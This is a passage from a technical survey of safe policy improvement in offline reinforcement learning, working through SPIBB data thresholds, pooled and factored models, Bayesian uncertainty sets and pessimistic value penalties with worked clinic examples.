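In the earlier three-state example, treatment sends 20% of patients to hospital, leaves 50% infected and cures 30%. In the first step of the chain, the patient either goes to hospital, with probability 0.2, or moves to an auxiliary state, with probability 0.8. In the second step, a patient in the auxiliary state moves to "infected" with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 or to "cured" with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Multiplying along the chain recovers the original probabilities, 0.8 · 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.8 · 0.375 = 0.3.

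The auxiliary state has a single action, no reward and no discounting, so the extra step doesn't affect returns. If the three outcomes have values of 0, 5 and 10, the expected value is

0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · (0.625 · 5 + 0.375 · 10) = 5.5,

the same as before the split.

The records split in the same way. Suppose that of 200 treated patients, 40 went to hospital, 100 stayed infected and 60 recovered. The first step then has 40 records of patients going to hospital and 160 of patients who did not, and the second step has 100 records of patients staying infected and 60 of patients recovering. The estimated probability of staying infected is (160/200) · (100/160) = 100/200, as it was in M̂. A patient who recovered now contributes two records, but together they contain no more information than the original one.

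Every policy thus has the same return in the split model as in the original, for both M̂ and the true model. A guarantee proved for the split model therefore also holds for the original, so the analyst doesn't have to build the split model and can run ordinary SPIBB, changing only the formula.

A pair with k successors needs k − 2 auxiliary states, which gives the split model at most |S|²|A| states. Each step has two outcomes, so 2^|S| becomes 2² = 4, and the new threshold is

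N∧ = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(8|S|²|A|² / δ).

Steps with three outcomes would give the same bound, and steps with four or more would give a worse one. Using more outcomes per step requires fewer auxiliary states, but makes each step harder to estimate.

With 100 states, the logarithm falls from 78.3 to 16.4 and the threshold falls from 100 million to about 21 million, a factor of 4.8. The paper mentions a factor of 10 for models of around a hundred states, but its formulas give that factor only at about 250 states. With 25 states, the threshold falls from 32 million to 17 million. The old formula gives a lower threshold in very small models, but with four actions the new threshold is lower from seven states upwards.

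### A gap in the proof

The argument has a problem in the steps after the first. Wienhöft and colleagues reuse SPIBB's original proof, in which an option runs from one well-observed action to the next. They classify the steps in auxiliary states as rare actions, so an option runs through the whole chain and can end in any of the original successors. But the proof applies Weissman's inequality as if there were only two possible outcomes. In the example, this limits the error in the share of patients who go to hospital, but not the error in how the other 160 patients divide between "infected" and "cured".

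If an action has 100 equally likely successors, the L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is typically about 7.9/√N. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the new formula gives a limit of 5.7/√N. A typical data set would exceed that limit, so it can't be a valid bound for the whole distribution.

The theorem's conclusion may still be right, because safety depends on accurate returns, which don't require an accurate estimate of every transition probability. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents bounds under which learning from fixed data succeeds with far fewer records than the transition model has entries. Pessimistic penalties that protect the estimate of a single value function rely on the same fact. But the theorem would need a new proof along those lines, and until it has one, the reduced thresholds are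 best read as plausible estimates.

### A narrower interval from the beta distribution

A step with two outcomes has only one unknown, the probability p of the first outcome. Wienhöft and colleagues use this to replace Weissman's inequality with an exact calculation. If p is equally likely beforehand to be anything between 0 and 1, and k of n records show the first outcome, then p has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The interval that contains p with a given probability is widest when the records split evenly. Its width is therefore at most

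1 − 2 · I⁻¹(n/2 + 1, n/2 + 1),

where I⁻¹ is the point below which the beta distribution with those two parameters has probability δ_T/2. Here δ_T is the share of δ allotted to one pair, δ/(|S|²|A|²). The width takes the place of the L1 radius in the formula for ζ, and a binary search finds the smallest threshold for which ζ is acceptable.

The main theorem omits the 2 in front of I⁻¹, but the supporting lemma and the paper's summary table include it. The 2 must be intended, because I⁻¹ approaches one half as the clinic's records accumulate, and without the 2 the width would never fall below one half.

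For 200 records and an error probability of 5%, the beta interval corresponds to an L1 radius of about 0.14, compared with 0.19 from Weissman's inequality. The table gives the thresholds from the three formulas, in millions of observations per pair, for the same settings as before.

| States | Original SPIBB | Two successors | Two successors, beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 17 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 21 | 16 |
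| 1,000 | 902 | 27 | 22 |

The original threshold grows in proportion to the number of states, while the other two grow only with the logarithm of that number. The beta version also changes the meaning of the guarantee, because its probability is over the unknown p, given a uniform prior, rather than over the data. The prior has almost no influence with counts this high, but the beta version has the same gap described above because it uses the same chains.

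The paper calls it infeasible in practice to collect more than 10 million observations per pair for a model with only 100 states. For its experiments, it therefore picks a SPIBB threshold by hand, calculates the resulting ζ, and uses the new formulas to find the lower thresholds that give the same ζ. On the gridworld at δ = 0.1, the two-successor formula lowers a threshold of 20 to about 11.

The benchmarks were the gridworld and the Wet Chicken boat problem, with 25 states each, and the 376-state Resource Gathering problem. Over 1,000 repetitions for each data size, SPIBB with the lower thresholds needed less data to improve on the baseline and to approach the best policy. On the gridworld, the beta version began to improve with about half as much data as the original. Plain optimisation of M̂ again had bad runs well below the baseline on all three problems.

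This is weak evidence for the new bounds, however. All the thresholds in a comparison share the same ζ, but that ζ is too large to rule out even the worst possible loss. The experiments show the effect of lowering SPIBB's threshold, which an analyst could have done by hand.

### Models made of separate variables

Knowing how the system works can reduce the amount of data needed more than a better inequality can. A state often consists of several variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Simão and Matthijs Spaan (2019) give the example of a heating system for three rooms. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature doesn't depend on the third. An analyst can predict it from every record with matching temperatures in the first two rooms, regardless of the third.

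The factored version of SPIBB estimates a separate distribution for each variable, given the action and the variables that influence it (its parents). It treats a state-action pair as well observed only if every distribution involved has enough records. For an L1 error of at most ε in the whole transition, each distribution needs

(2n² / ε²) · log(q · 2^v / δ)

records, where n is the number of variables, v the number of values a variable can take and q the number of distributions to estimate. The factor n² appears because the errors of the variables add up, so each one may contribute only ε/n.

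Ten rooms in a row, each either warm or cold, have 1,024 possible states. A room's next temperature depends on the current temperatures of at most three rooms, which have eight combinations. With four actions and δ = 0.1, the distribution for one combination and action needs about 30% more records than a state-action pair does in the unfactored model, because the factor of n² raises the requirement slightly more than removing 2^1024 lowers it. But each record of a room and its two neighbours counts for all 128 states with the same three temperatures, so if the data are spread evenly, the total number of records needed for each action is about a hundred times smaller.

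Simão tested the method on Taxi, a standard problem with four variables and 500 states in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger. Factored SPIBB improved on the baseline with 20 trajectories, while ordinary SPIBB needed 50. The table shows returns with 50 trajectories, and the baseline's value was −25.9.

| Method | Mean | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain optimisation | −16.4 | −27.2 |
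| SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| SPIBB, variant | −16.6 | −19.7 |
| Factored plain optimisation | 5.6 | −4.7 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Factored SPIBB, variant | −1.1 | −4.3 |

Most of the gain at this size comes from the factored model. Plain optimisation with that model had the best mean, and its 1st percentile was better than factored SPIBB's. It was unsafe only on smaller data sets, where it fell below the baseline but the SPIBB methods didn't. The comparison also depends on how the thresholds were tuned. They were the lowest values that kept each method safe in the simulator, 10 for the ordinary methods and 20 for the factored ones.

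A second problem, SysAdmin, models eight computers connected in a ring. One test used a baseline that always took the second-best action, so the data for each state covered only that action. Only the factored methods could improve on this baseline, because they learned what an action does from other states where the baseline had taken it.

All this assumes that the analyst knows which variables influence which. Simão also combined SPIBB with algorithms that learn this structure from the data, given only the maximum number of parents a variable can have. In a stock-trading simulation, the method given the structure found the best policy with about 50 trajectories. The better of two structure-learning versions needed 200, and ordinary SPIBB needed 10,000. On Taxi, where the variables are less independent, learning the structure made the method slightly more cautious than ordinary SPIBB.

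In a simulation of a steel plant, the baseline was a rule for when to launch each ladle of scrap metal, and both ordinary and factored SPIBB steadily improved on it. But engineers who write such rules consider only the situations the rule itself leads to. A small change in policy can bring the plant into a state the rule doesn't cover, and then SPIBB has no baseline to copy.

### Probabilities that recur across the model

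A robot on an icy grid may have the same chance of slipping on every square. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses this knowledge by labelling each transition with an expression in unknown parameters, such as p for slipping and 1 − p for moving as intended. The method pools the records of state-action pairs that have the same set of labels, both to estimate the probabilities and to reach the threshold. If fifty squares have identical labels and ten records each, pooling gives each square a count of 500.

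The analyst must know which probabilities are equal but doesn't need to know their values. The method doesn't use all of this knowledge, because it pools data from two state-action pairs only if all their labels match. For example, it doesn't pool data from an action whose outcomes have probabilities p and 1 − p with data from one whose outcomes have probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q, although both datasets contain information about p.

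The paper adds a preprocessing step that needs only the rewards and a list of the possible transitions, not data. For each state, it calculates the return the agent can guarantee even if every transition goes as badly as possible, and the return each action could bring if every transition went as well as possible. If an action's best-case return is below the guaranteed return, no optimal policy takes that action, so the method deletes it. Otherwise, SPIBB might have to keep taking the action as often as the baseline does because the data contain too few records of it. A more exact test, which takes the shared parameters into account, was too slow. On the gridworld, one solver took six hours to show that a single action could not be deleted, and another stopped without an answer after twelve.

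The experiments covered five problems, with 1,024 random seeds each and a threshold of 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the gridworld and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Deleting actions reduced it by a factor of about 100 in Taxi and Pac-Man and had no effect on the other three problems. In Taxi, the only problem where both techniques applied, combining them worked best.

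However, in Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, some policies fell further below the baseline with pooling than without it. According to the paper, this happens because a wrong estimate now affects many pairs at once. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold to 1,000 suppressed the effect and kept the savings. The paper notes that all losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is weak reassurance because ζ was about 2,895 in Taxi.

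### Why pooled records can mislead SPIBB

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* states that SPIBB's correctness proof still holds unchanged with pooling, because pooling only merges identical experiments. Simão likewise carries the original proof over to factored models. But besides the number of records, that proof relies on each record of a well-observed action showing what happened afterwards, from that same state, under the baseline. Records borrowed from other states show what happened after the action was taken in those states instead.

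In the example of the clinic with fifty specialist units, ordinary SPIBB is safe because referrals from the main clinic are rare actions. Suppose that referred patients turn up with the same unknown probability everywhere, and that other wards in the records have made millions of referrals to other places. Pooling then marks the main clinic's referrals as well observed. The probability of turning up is estimated very accurately, but the value of each unit is still estimated from only three patients, so the algorithm will send everybody to a unit where all three happened to recover.

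Raising the threshold doesn't help in this case, because the pooled count is already in the millions. A sound version would also have to check that the states a borrowed action leads to have enough records of their own. The paper's benchmarks may contain few cases like this, since a higher threshold did help in rock-paper-scissors, but an analyst who wants to pool records can't assume such cases are rare in a hospital.

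### Bayesian sets that shrink or move

The methods above keep SPIBB but change how it counts data. Petrik and Russell instead change the L1 set, aiming to raise the lower bound on a policy's return using the same data.

Their first method puts a prior on the transition probabilities and draws samples from the posterior. It centres the L1 ball on the posterior mean and picks the smallest radius that leaves out at most a fraction δ/(|S||A|) of the samples. In their example, one action, taken ten times, led to three states 3, 2 and 5 times. With δ = 0.1 and one action per state, Weissman's inequality gives a radius of 1.05, more than half the maximum of 2. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian radius is about 0.6. An informative prior can shrink the ball much further.

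A ball that contains the true distribution is still larger than necessary, because its guarantee covers every policy and every possible set of state values at once. To show how much larger, Petrik and Russell consider the case where the analyst knows the order of the states from best to worst. The bound then only has to cover errors in the probability of landing in the best state, the best two, the best three, and so on, which makes about |S| sets instead of 2^|S|. In the earlier example with 100 states and two actions, a radius of 0.4 would require 153 observations of each state-action pair instead of 962.

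Their second method, RSVF, protects only the values that matter for the policy it returns.

1. Pick a first guess at the value of each state, and put it on a list.
2. For each state-action pair, use the posterior samples to find a level that the expected next value exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(|S||A|). Do this for every set of values on the list.
3. Find the smallest L1 ball that, for every set of values on the list, contains at least one distribution whose expected value is no higher than that level.
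4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls. If they also protect the values of the resulting policy, stop. Otherwise add those values to the list and return to step 2.

If the list holds only one set of values, the ball shrinks to a single point. That point needn't contain the true distribution, or even lie near it, as long as its worst case is pessimistic enough. This argument holds in the Bayesian reading because the data are fixed, and so are the values computed from them. It fails in the frequentist reading, where the data are random and the values vary with them. The loop may never end, in which case the algorithm uses the first method's balls where necessary.

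Petrik and Russell first tested a single transition to five states with known values, using 200 simulated data sets and a 95% confidence level. The lower bounds from Weissman's inequality and from the first Bayesian method were never too high. RSVF gave the tightest bounds, which were too high in about 5% of cases, the maximum the guarantee allows. The prior that the methods used was correct by construction, because the true probabilities were drawn from it.

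The pattern was similar in two complete MDPs. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark, the first method with a uniform prior was only slightly better than Weissman's inequality, and RSVF was much better. The other problem, controlling a growing animal population, had 20 states and a prior based on a growth model. The first method gained from this prior, and RSVF gained more. None of the robust methods gave too high a bound in either problem, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

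These bounds apply to a policy's return and don't compare it with a baseline. A clinic could adopt the new policy when its lower bound exceeds the doctors' known cure rate, but in sequential problems it would face the same all-or-nothing decision as with other separate tests. The calculation also gets harder as models grow. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 posterior samples per state-action pair. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the method requires the level that only one sample in 4,000 falls below, and 1,000 samples are too few to estimate it.

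## Pessimistic penalties in place of L1 sets, 2020 to 2026

Petrik and Russell shrank the L1 set until it protected only the values that mattered for the returned policy, but their argument works only in the Bayesian reading. From 2020 onwards, researchers got a similar benefit in the frequentist reading by dropping the set altogether. They subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, larger where there are fewer records, and pick the policy with the highest penalised value. Most of this work belongs to offline reinforcement learning, the wider study of learning from fixed data, and usually compares a policy with the best possible one instead of a baseline.

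Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, applied the harshest penalty by giving the lowest possible value, zero, to every state-action pair whose share of the data falls below a threshold. The threshold applies to the pair because even an action that doctors always choose in some state has few records if the state is rare. With enough data, the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the best policy that seldom leaves the well-covered pairs. Other methods replace the cut-off with a penalty that shrinks gradually as records accumulate.

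### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes the algorithm for problems with a fixed number of visits. The algorithm works backwards from the last visit.

1. Set the value of everything after the last visit to zero.
2. For each state and action, use the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
3. Subtract the penalty b(s, a).
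4. If the result lies outside the range of possible returns, move it to the nearest possible value.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised value, and make that the value of the state.
6. Go back one visit and repeat from step 2.

For discounted rewards with no last visit, the algorithm repeats one update until the values settle:

Q(s, a) ← max{ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − b(s, a), 0 }, with V(s) = max_a Q(s, a).

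The penalty b only has to be at least as large as the error in step 2 at every state-action pair, with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is, the penalised values are never too high, so the returned policy does at least as well as its penalised value. The penalised values can be too low by up to 2b at each pair, because the estimate can be too low by b and the algorithm then subtracts another b.

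In a one-step problem, the true value of the chosen action is at least its penalised value, which is at least the penalised value of any other action. That in turn is at least the other action's true value minus 2b, where b is its penalty. Over many steps, the returned policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the other policy's path.

This bound leaves out the penalties on actions that only the returned policy takes. In the clinic with fifty rare treatments, the same three records that made a treatment's estimate too high also led the optimiser to pick it. Jin, Yang and Wang call this "spurious correlation", and the penalty removes it.

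For one-step decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) score each action by its average reward minus a penalty of √(log(2|A|/δ) / 2N(a)), where N(a) is the number of records for that action (*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*). With 51 treatments and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a treatment with three records is 1.13, so even three successes out of three give a score below zero. The usual treatment has a penalty of 0.045 and a score of about 0.555. The clinic therefore gives everybody the usual treatment, and the cure rate rises from about 58% to 60%.

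### Why an L1 ball costs more

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets penalties beside the other form of pessimism, which optimises the worst case over a set of models. For an L1 ball, the two nearly coincide, because robust planning also deducts a penalty from each action, as the reward-adjusted MDP did in 2016. The robust penalty is at most half the radius times the range of values. With Weissman's radius, and leaving out the discount factor, it is

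range · √( log(2^|S| · |S||A| / δ) / 2N ).

Now suppose someone fixes the value of every state before seeing the data. The values of the next states in the N records are then N independent numbers within the range, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average directly. To cover all state-action pairs, the penalty has to be

range · √( log(2 · |S||A| / δ) / 2N ).

The formulas are the same except that 2 replaces 2^|S|. The table compares them for 78 observations, a value range of 10, four actions and δ = 0.1.

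| States | L1 penalty | Hoeffding penalty | Observations at which the L1 penalty is as small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 249 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 674 |
| 1,000 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 4,862 |

The L1 figures are before truncation. The penalty cannot exceed 10 when values differ by at most 10, so the figure of 21.2 for 1,000 states means that the L1 ball contains every possible transition distribution.

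The L1 ball is conservative because it guards against errors for every possible value function at once. For any set of errors in the observed frequencies, the worst-case value function gives the highest value to every state whose frequency is too high and the lowest value to the rest. Few real value functions line up with the errors this way. Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely states. After 78 observations, about 46 of them have never appeared, and the observed frequencies typically misplace 46% of the probability. Yet if values range from 0 to 10, the estimated average next value has a standard error of at most 0.57.

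*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a Bernstein-type inequality, which uses the variance of the next state's value. In the earlier three-state example, with values of 0, 5 and 10, this variance is 12.25, about half the maximum of 25 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. But Bernstein bounds have a second term that is large when data are scarce. With the empirical Bernstein inequality from the 2015 tests and the settings for 25 states, the penalty at 78 observations is 3.8, compared with 2.2 under Hoeffding's inequality. At 7,800 observations it is 0.18, compared with 0.22.

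### A value function learned from the same data

Hoeffding's inequality requires a value function that does not depend on the records, but the algorithm computes its value function from them. If patients often return to a state, a lucky run of recoveries there raises the computed value of returning to it, and the algorithm then uses the same records to estimate how good it is to return. The L1 penalty avoids this problem because it covers every value function, including one chosen after seeing the data. Jin, Yang and Wang require their penalty to cover the error for the learned value function, so anyone who proposes a penalty has to prove that it does.

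Rashidinejad and colleagues use fresh records in every round of value iteration, so the values from earlier rounds are independent of the new records. But splitting the data this way is wasteful, because with γ = 0.95, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 90 rounds, and a state-action pair observed 78 times averages less than one observation per round.

Li and colleagues reuse all the records and justify this with a leave-one-out argument, which has three steps.

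1. For a given state s, imagine a copy of the estimated model in which s is a dead end that pays a fixed reward at every step. The value function of the copy doesn't depend on the records from s, so the usual inequalities apply.
2. For one particular fixed reward, s has the same value in the copy as in the original. All other states then have the same values too.
3. That reward depends on the data, so the proof covers a fine grid of possible rewards with a union bound.

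The records from s affect the rest of the value function only through the value of s, which is a single number. Covering a grid of possible values for that number adds a logarithmic term, whereas covering every value function adds a term proportional to the number of states.

The proof assumes that the records are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but successive visits by the same patient are not independent. For problems with a fixed number of visits, Li and colleagues handle this dependence by subsampling the data.

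Researchers studying learners that can still experiment had already made the same change. Li and colleagues cite UCRL2, a 2010 algorithm that put confidence regions around the transition probabilities, and 2017 work that bounded the optimal values instead and needed much less data.

### Single-policy coverage and the minimax rate

How much data a penalty method needs depends on how well the records cover the policy that it has to match. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of π's visits that go to state s and action a, with later visits discounted, and let d^D(s, a) be the pair's share of the data. The coverage coefficient of π is

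C = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

Single-policy coverage means C is finite for one policy of interest, usually the best one. Older theory required a bound on C for all policies at once.

In the clinic with fifty rare treatments, always giving the usual treatment has C = 1/0.925 = 1.08. Always giving one particular rare treatment has C = 667, equal to its importance weight. Over several visits, C and the importance weight can differ. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, take a process with a single state and two actions, where the baseline chooses between the actions by tossing a coin. A policy that always takes the same action has C = 2 however long the process lasts, while its importance weight reaches about a million after twenty steps. But coverage can be poor enough that C is also about a million, as in Guo and colleagues' example,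 where only patients who receive treatment B at all twenty visits recover.

Li and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of records needed to come within ε of the best policy is on the order of

S · C / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

where S is the number of states and C belongs to the best policy. This leaves out logarithmic factors. (A slightly sharper version replaces d^π with 1/S wherever it is larger than that.) The rate is minimax optimal, which means that no algorithm can improve on it in every problem. To prove this, they construct two models that are so similar that, with fewer records, any algorithm has at least a one in eight chance of failing on one of them.

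Rashidinejad and colleagues had earlier obtained the same formula with (1 − γ)⁵. Reusing the records removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the data no longer have to be divided among the rounds. The Bernstein penalty removes another, because the variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole return, which is bounded, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for the maximum variance at every step. With γ = 0.95, the two changes together reduce the data requirement by a factor of 400.

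The upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow. For 25 states, C = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.4 (2% of the largest possible return), the formula gives 1.25 million records. With Li and colleagues' constants, their first theorem requires about 156 trillion, and their second proves only that about 50 are too few. The rate is therefore useful for comparing algorithms, but a clinic can't use it to decide how many records to collect.

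In the earlier example of an untried treatment that would cure 90% of patients, the clinic can improve on the baseline even though C is infinite for the best policy. Steier writes that consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions when C is infinite, but this is too strong if "improvement" means doing better than the baseline.

By November 2026, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, could describe the data requirements for average returns in finite models as well understood. They study an objective that also counts variation between outcomes. It replaces the mean of an uncertain result X with −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βX)], which gives bad results extra weight when β is positive. At β = 0.5, for example, an even chance of 0 or 20 counts as 1.4 instead of 10. Their lower bound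 on the number of records is on the order of

S · C / ((1 − γ)β²ε²) · (e^(β/(1−γ)) + e^(−β/(1−γ)) − 2).

As β approaches zero, this becomes the rate for average returns. With γ = 0.95, it is 220 times that rate at β = 0.5 and about 1.2 million times at β = 1. Protecting individual patients from bad outcomes can therefore take far more data than protecting the average outcome.

### What the rate implies for a baseline

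If the baseline generated the data, its coverage coefficient C is 1, as Jiang and Xie note, provided that the data follow the baseline's discounted distribution of visits. Records usually count all visits equally instead of discounting later ones. With twenty visits per patient and γ = 0.95, equal counting can raise C to about 1.6.

Setting C = 1 in the minimax rate does not quite give a guarantee against the baseline. The theorem is about an optimal policy that takes one action in each state, while doctors may use several. But the bound of twice the penalties along a policy's path holds for any policy, including π_b. With the Hoeffding penalty and about N · d^D(s, a) records of each pair, the possible loss against the baseline is at most

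(2γ · range / (1 − γ)) · √( K · log(2|S||A|/δ) / 2N ),

where K is the number of state-action pairs that the baseline uses and N is now the total number of records. K replaces S because the penalties have to cover every action that the doctors take.

For 25 states, four actions, returns between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, limiting the loss to 0.1 with the penalty requires about 55 million records in total. SPIBB's theorem requires 32 million records for each state-action pair on which the policy may depart from the baseline. The comparison somewhat favors the penalty because the calculation of its total treats the value function as fixed, and a full proof would need more data.

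With only 550,000 records, the pessimistic bound allows a loss of 1, the largest possible, so it guarantees nothing, while SPIBB with its theoretical threshold returns the baseline. With plenty of data, the pessimistic guarantee is stronger because it holds against every well-covered policy, not only the baseline.

### When the best lower bound is worse than the baseline

Suppose a clinic has records of 2,000 patients. Half received a local treatment that cures 50%. The doctors referred the other half to fifty specialist units, twenty patients to each. Every unit has a single established treatment, which cures 80%, so the baseline cures 65% overall. Assume that referral causes no delay and that the observed rates equal the true ones.

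With δ = 0.1, the penalty on the local treatment is 6 percentage points, so its score is 44%. The penalty on each unit's treatment is 42 points, which leaves 38%, and the referral adds a penalty of 6 more. Pessimistic value iteration therefore stops all referrals, and the cure rate falls from 65% to 50%. Planning against the worst model in an L1 set leads to the same choice.

| Method | Patients referred | True cure rate |
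|---|---|---|
| Highest penalised return | None | 50% |
| Baseline | Half | 65% |
| Exact robust baseline regret | Half | 65% |
| SPIBB with a threshold of 100 | All | 80% |

Referral is clearly better in the data. Of the 1,000 referred patients, 800 recovered, so the overall cure rate after referral has a standard error of only 1.3 points. But the penalties are applied to each unit separately, as if all fifty could be 42 points worse than their estimates at once. SPIBB keeps the units' treatments unchanged and judges referral by its overall result. The pessimistic guarantee still holds, because the penalties along the baseline's path are so large that the guarantee allows a loss of about 53 points. With sixty patients in each unit, the pessimistic method would refer everybody.

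Liu and colleagues' rule would also stop the referrals if its threshold excluded units with only twenty patients, because it would value each of those units at zero. The rule does better than SPIBB in their own experiments, but in those problems the data cover the best policy and SPIBB has to estimate the baseline, which makes copying the baseline in rare states risky. They accept that SPIBB is robust to this problem when the baseline is known. In the referral example, each unit has only one treatment, so the baseline doesn't need to be estimated.

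Jiang and Xie explain the difference in terms of the objective. In a known model, maximising the return ρ(π, M) and maximising the difference ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_ref, M) from a reference policy π_ref lead to the same policy, because the reference's return is constant. When the planner takes the worst case over a set of models, the reference's return varies between models, so the two objectives can favour different policies. Optimising the difference can also bring the policy close to other well-covered policies, but only if the data cover the reference, as they automatically do when the reference generated them.

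When the baseline is the reference, this is the robust baseline regret of 2016, which is safe but NP-hard to compute over an L1 set. Penalty methods are fast because they bound each policy's return separately, but they then need an acceptance test to be safe. In the referral example, the test compares 44% with 65% and keeps the baseline. This prevents the loss but misses the policy that cures 80%.

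## Neural networks and large state spaces

SPIBB, L1 sets and pessimistic penalties all depend on counting the records of each state-action pair. If a clinic describes its patients by twenty yes-or-no test results, there are 2²⁰ states, about a million, and most never appear among 2,000 patients. If it also records temperature and blood pressure to several decimals, hardly any state occurs twice. Almost every count is then 0 or 1, so SPIBB returns the baseline.

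The required counts also grow with the number of states. For a million states, with four actions, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, SPIBB's original theorem requires about 930 billion observations of each state-action pair. The reduced formula of Wienhöft and colleagues, whose proof has a gap, still requires 45 million. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, conclude that count-based methods don't suit inputs such as video-game screens.

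### What breaks when states cannot be counted

The usual remedy is to replace the table of values with a function, often a neural network, that takes a description of the state and returns a value for each action. Value estimates for one patient then draw on records of similar patients. This approach requires a new kind of assumption, about which functions the network can represent.

The natural assumption is realizability, which means that some setting of the network gives the true values. This is enough in most of machine learning, but Jiang and Xie stress that it often isn't in reinforcement learning, because the standard method repeatedly fits the reward plus γ times its own previous estimate for the next state, rather than the true values. The network must also be able to represent each of these targets, a much stronger condition called Bellman completeness.

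A classic two-state example shows the difference. All rewards are zero, the first state leads to the second, and the second leads to itself. The function has one adjustable number w and gives the states the values w and 2w. Setting w = 0 is exactly right, so realizability holds. But each round fits both states to the same target, 2γw, and with equal data the least-squares answer is

new w = (2γw + 2 · 2γw) / 5 = 1.2γw.

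At γ = 0.95, w grows by 14% per round, so after fifty rounds the error is about 700 times its initial size. More data would not help, and a bigger network does not reliably help, because each function it adds creates another target that the network must also represent.

Checking the result is also hard. An analyst can compare image classifiers by their error rates on held-out pictures. The direct equivalent for policies is importance sampling, but the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Most published experiments, like the SPIBB benchmarks, avoid this problem by tuning settings in the true environment. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, call this common practice and follow it.

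### SPIBB with a neural network

Laroche and colleagues showed in 2019 that SPIBB doesn't need an explicit transition model. For each recorded transition, with reward r and next state s′, the algorithm fits Q(s, a) to the target

y = r + γ · Σ_{rare a′} π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + γ · (Σ_{other a′} π_b(a′ | s′)) · max_{other a′} Q(s′, a′).

The middle term uses the baseline's probabilities for rare actions, and the last term gives the remaining probability to the best well-observed action. If the next state is the one in the earlier three-action example, it is valued at 6.3, whereas ordinary Q-learning would value it at 9.

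SPIBB-DQN fits a deep Q-network, the type of network that learned to play Atari games in 2015, to these targets. It still has to decide which actions are rare, so it uses pseudo-counts, which estimate how much relevant experience the data contain. One way to get them is from a model of how common each state is. If the model gives a state probability p, and p′ after training on one more copy of it, then treating these as n/m and (n + 1)/(m + 1) gives

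n = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p).

A rise from 0.001 to 0.0011 corresponds to about ten observations. A simpler method is to count recorded uses of the action in nearby states, giving less weight to those further away. Either number is evidence only if the states it pools behave alike. Two nearly identical helicopter positions can have very different futures if one is about to leave the safe area.

Laroche and colleagues proved that in a finite MDP the targets have a single solution, which is the values of the policy that tabular SPIBB finds. The theorem does not cover a network with pseudo-counts, so SPIBB-DQN has no safety guarantee.

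Their navigation task was the simulated helicopter later used to test estimated baselines. On this task, SPIBB with a known baseline and enough data almost always beat that baseline. The state is only a position and a velocity, so distance is a sensible measure of similarity, though it is a much worse one for camera images. Laroche and colleagues believed SPIBB-DQN was the first algorithm to train a neural network "efficiently and reliably" on a fixed batch. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup presented another, BCQ, at the same conference.

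### Tree search for large discrete problems

Some problems have countable states but far too many for policy iteration, which updates every one. In *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) compute the SPIBB policy only for states that the agent actually reaches. Their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, runs at each real decision.

1. It simulates many possible futures in the estimated MDP, starting from the present state.
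2. In each simulated state, it takes rare actions with exactly their baseline probabilities. Otherwise it picks a well-observed action by a rule that favours high average returns but still tries the others occasionally.
3. It averages the simulated returns for each action.
4. In the real state, it again leaves rare actions at their baseline probabilities and gives the rest to the well-observed action with the best average.

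"Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search" presents MCTS-SPIBB and proves that its policy approaches SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. On three benchmarks, MCTS-SPIBB handled far larger problems than SPIBB could.

SPIBB's error term still applies when the policy search stops early, because it covers every policy that copies the baseline on rare state-action pairs, and an unfinished search still produces such a policy. Stopping early can reduce the predicted improvement or even make it negative, in which case the theorem adds the shortfall to the permitted loss.

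Tree search removes a limit on computation, but the data are still limited. A state that appears once in the records still has a count of one, however many futures the computer simulates from it. The method also needs an estimated MDP to simulate, so it doesn't solve the clinic's problem with decimals.

### Comparing policies inside learned models

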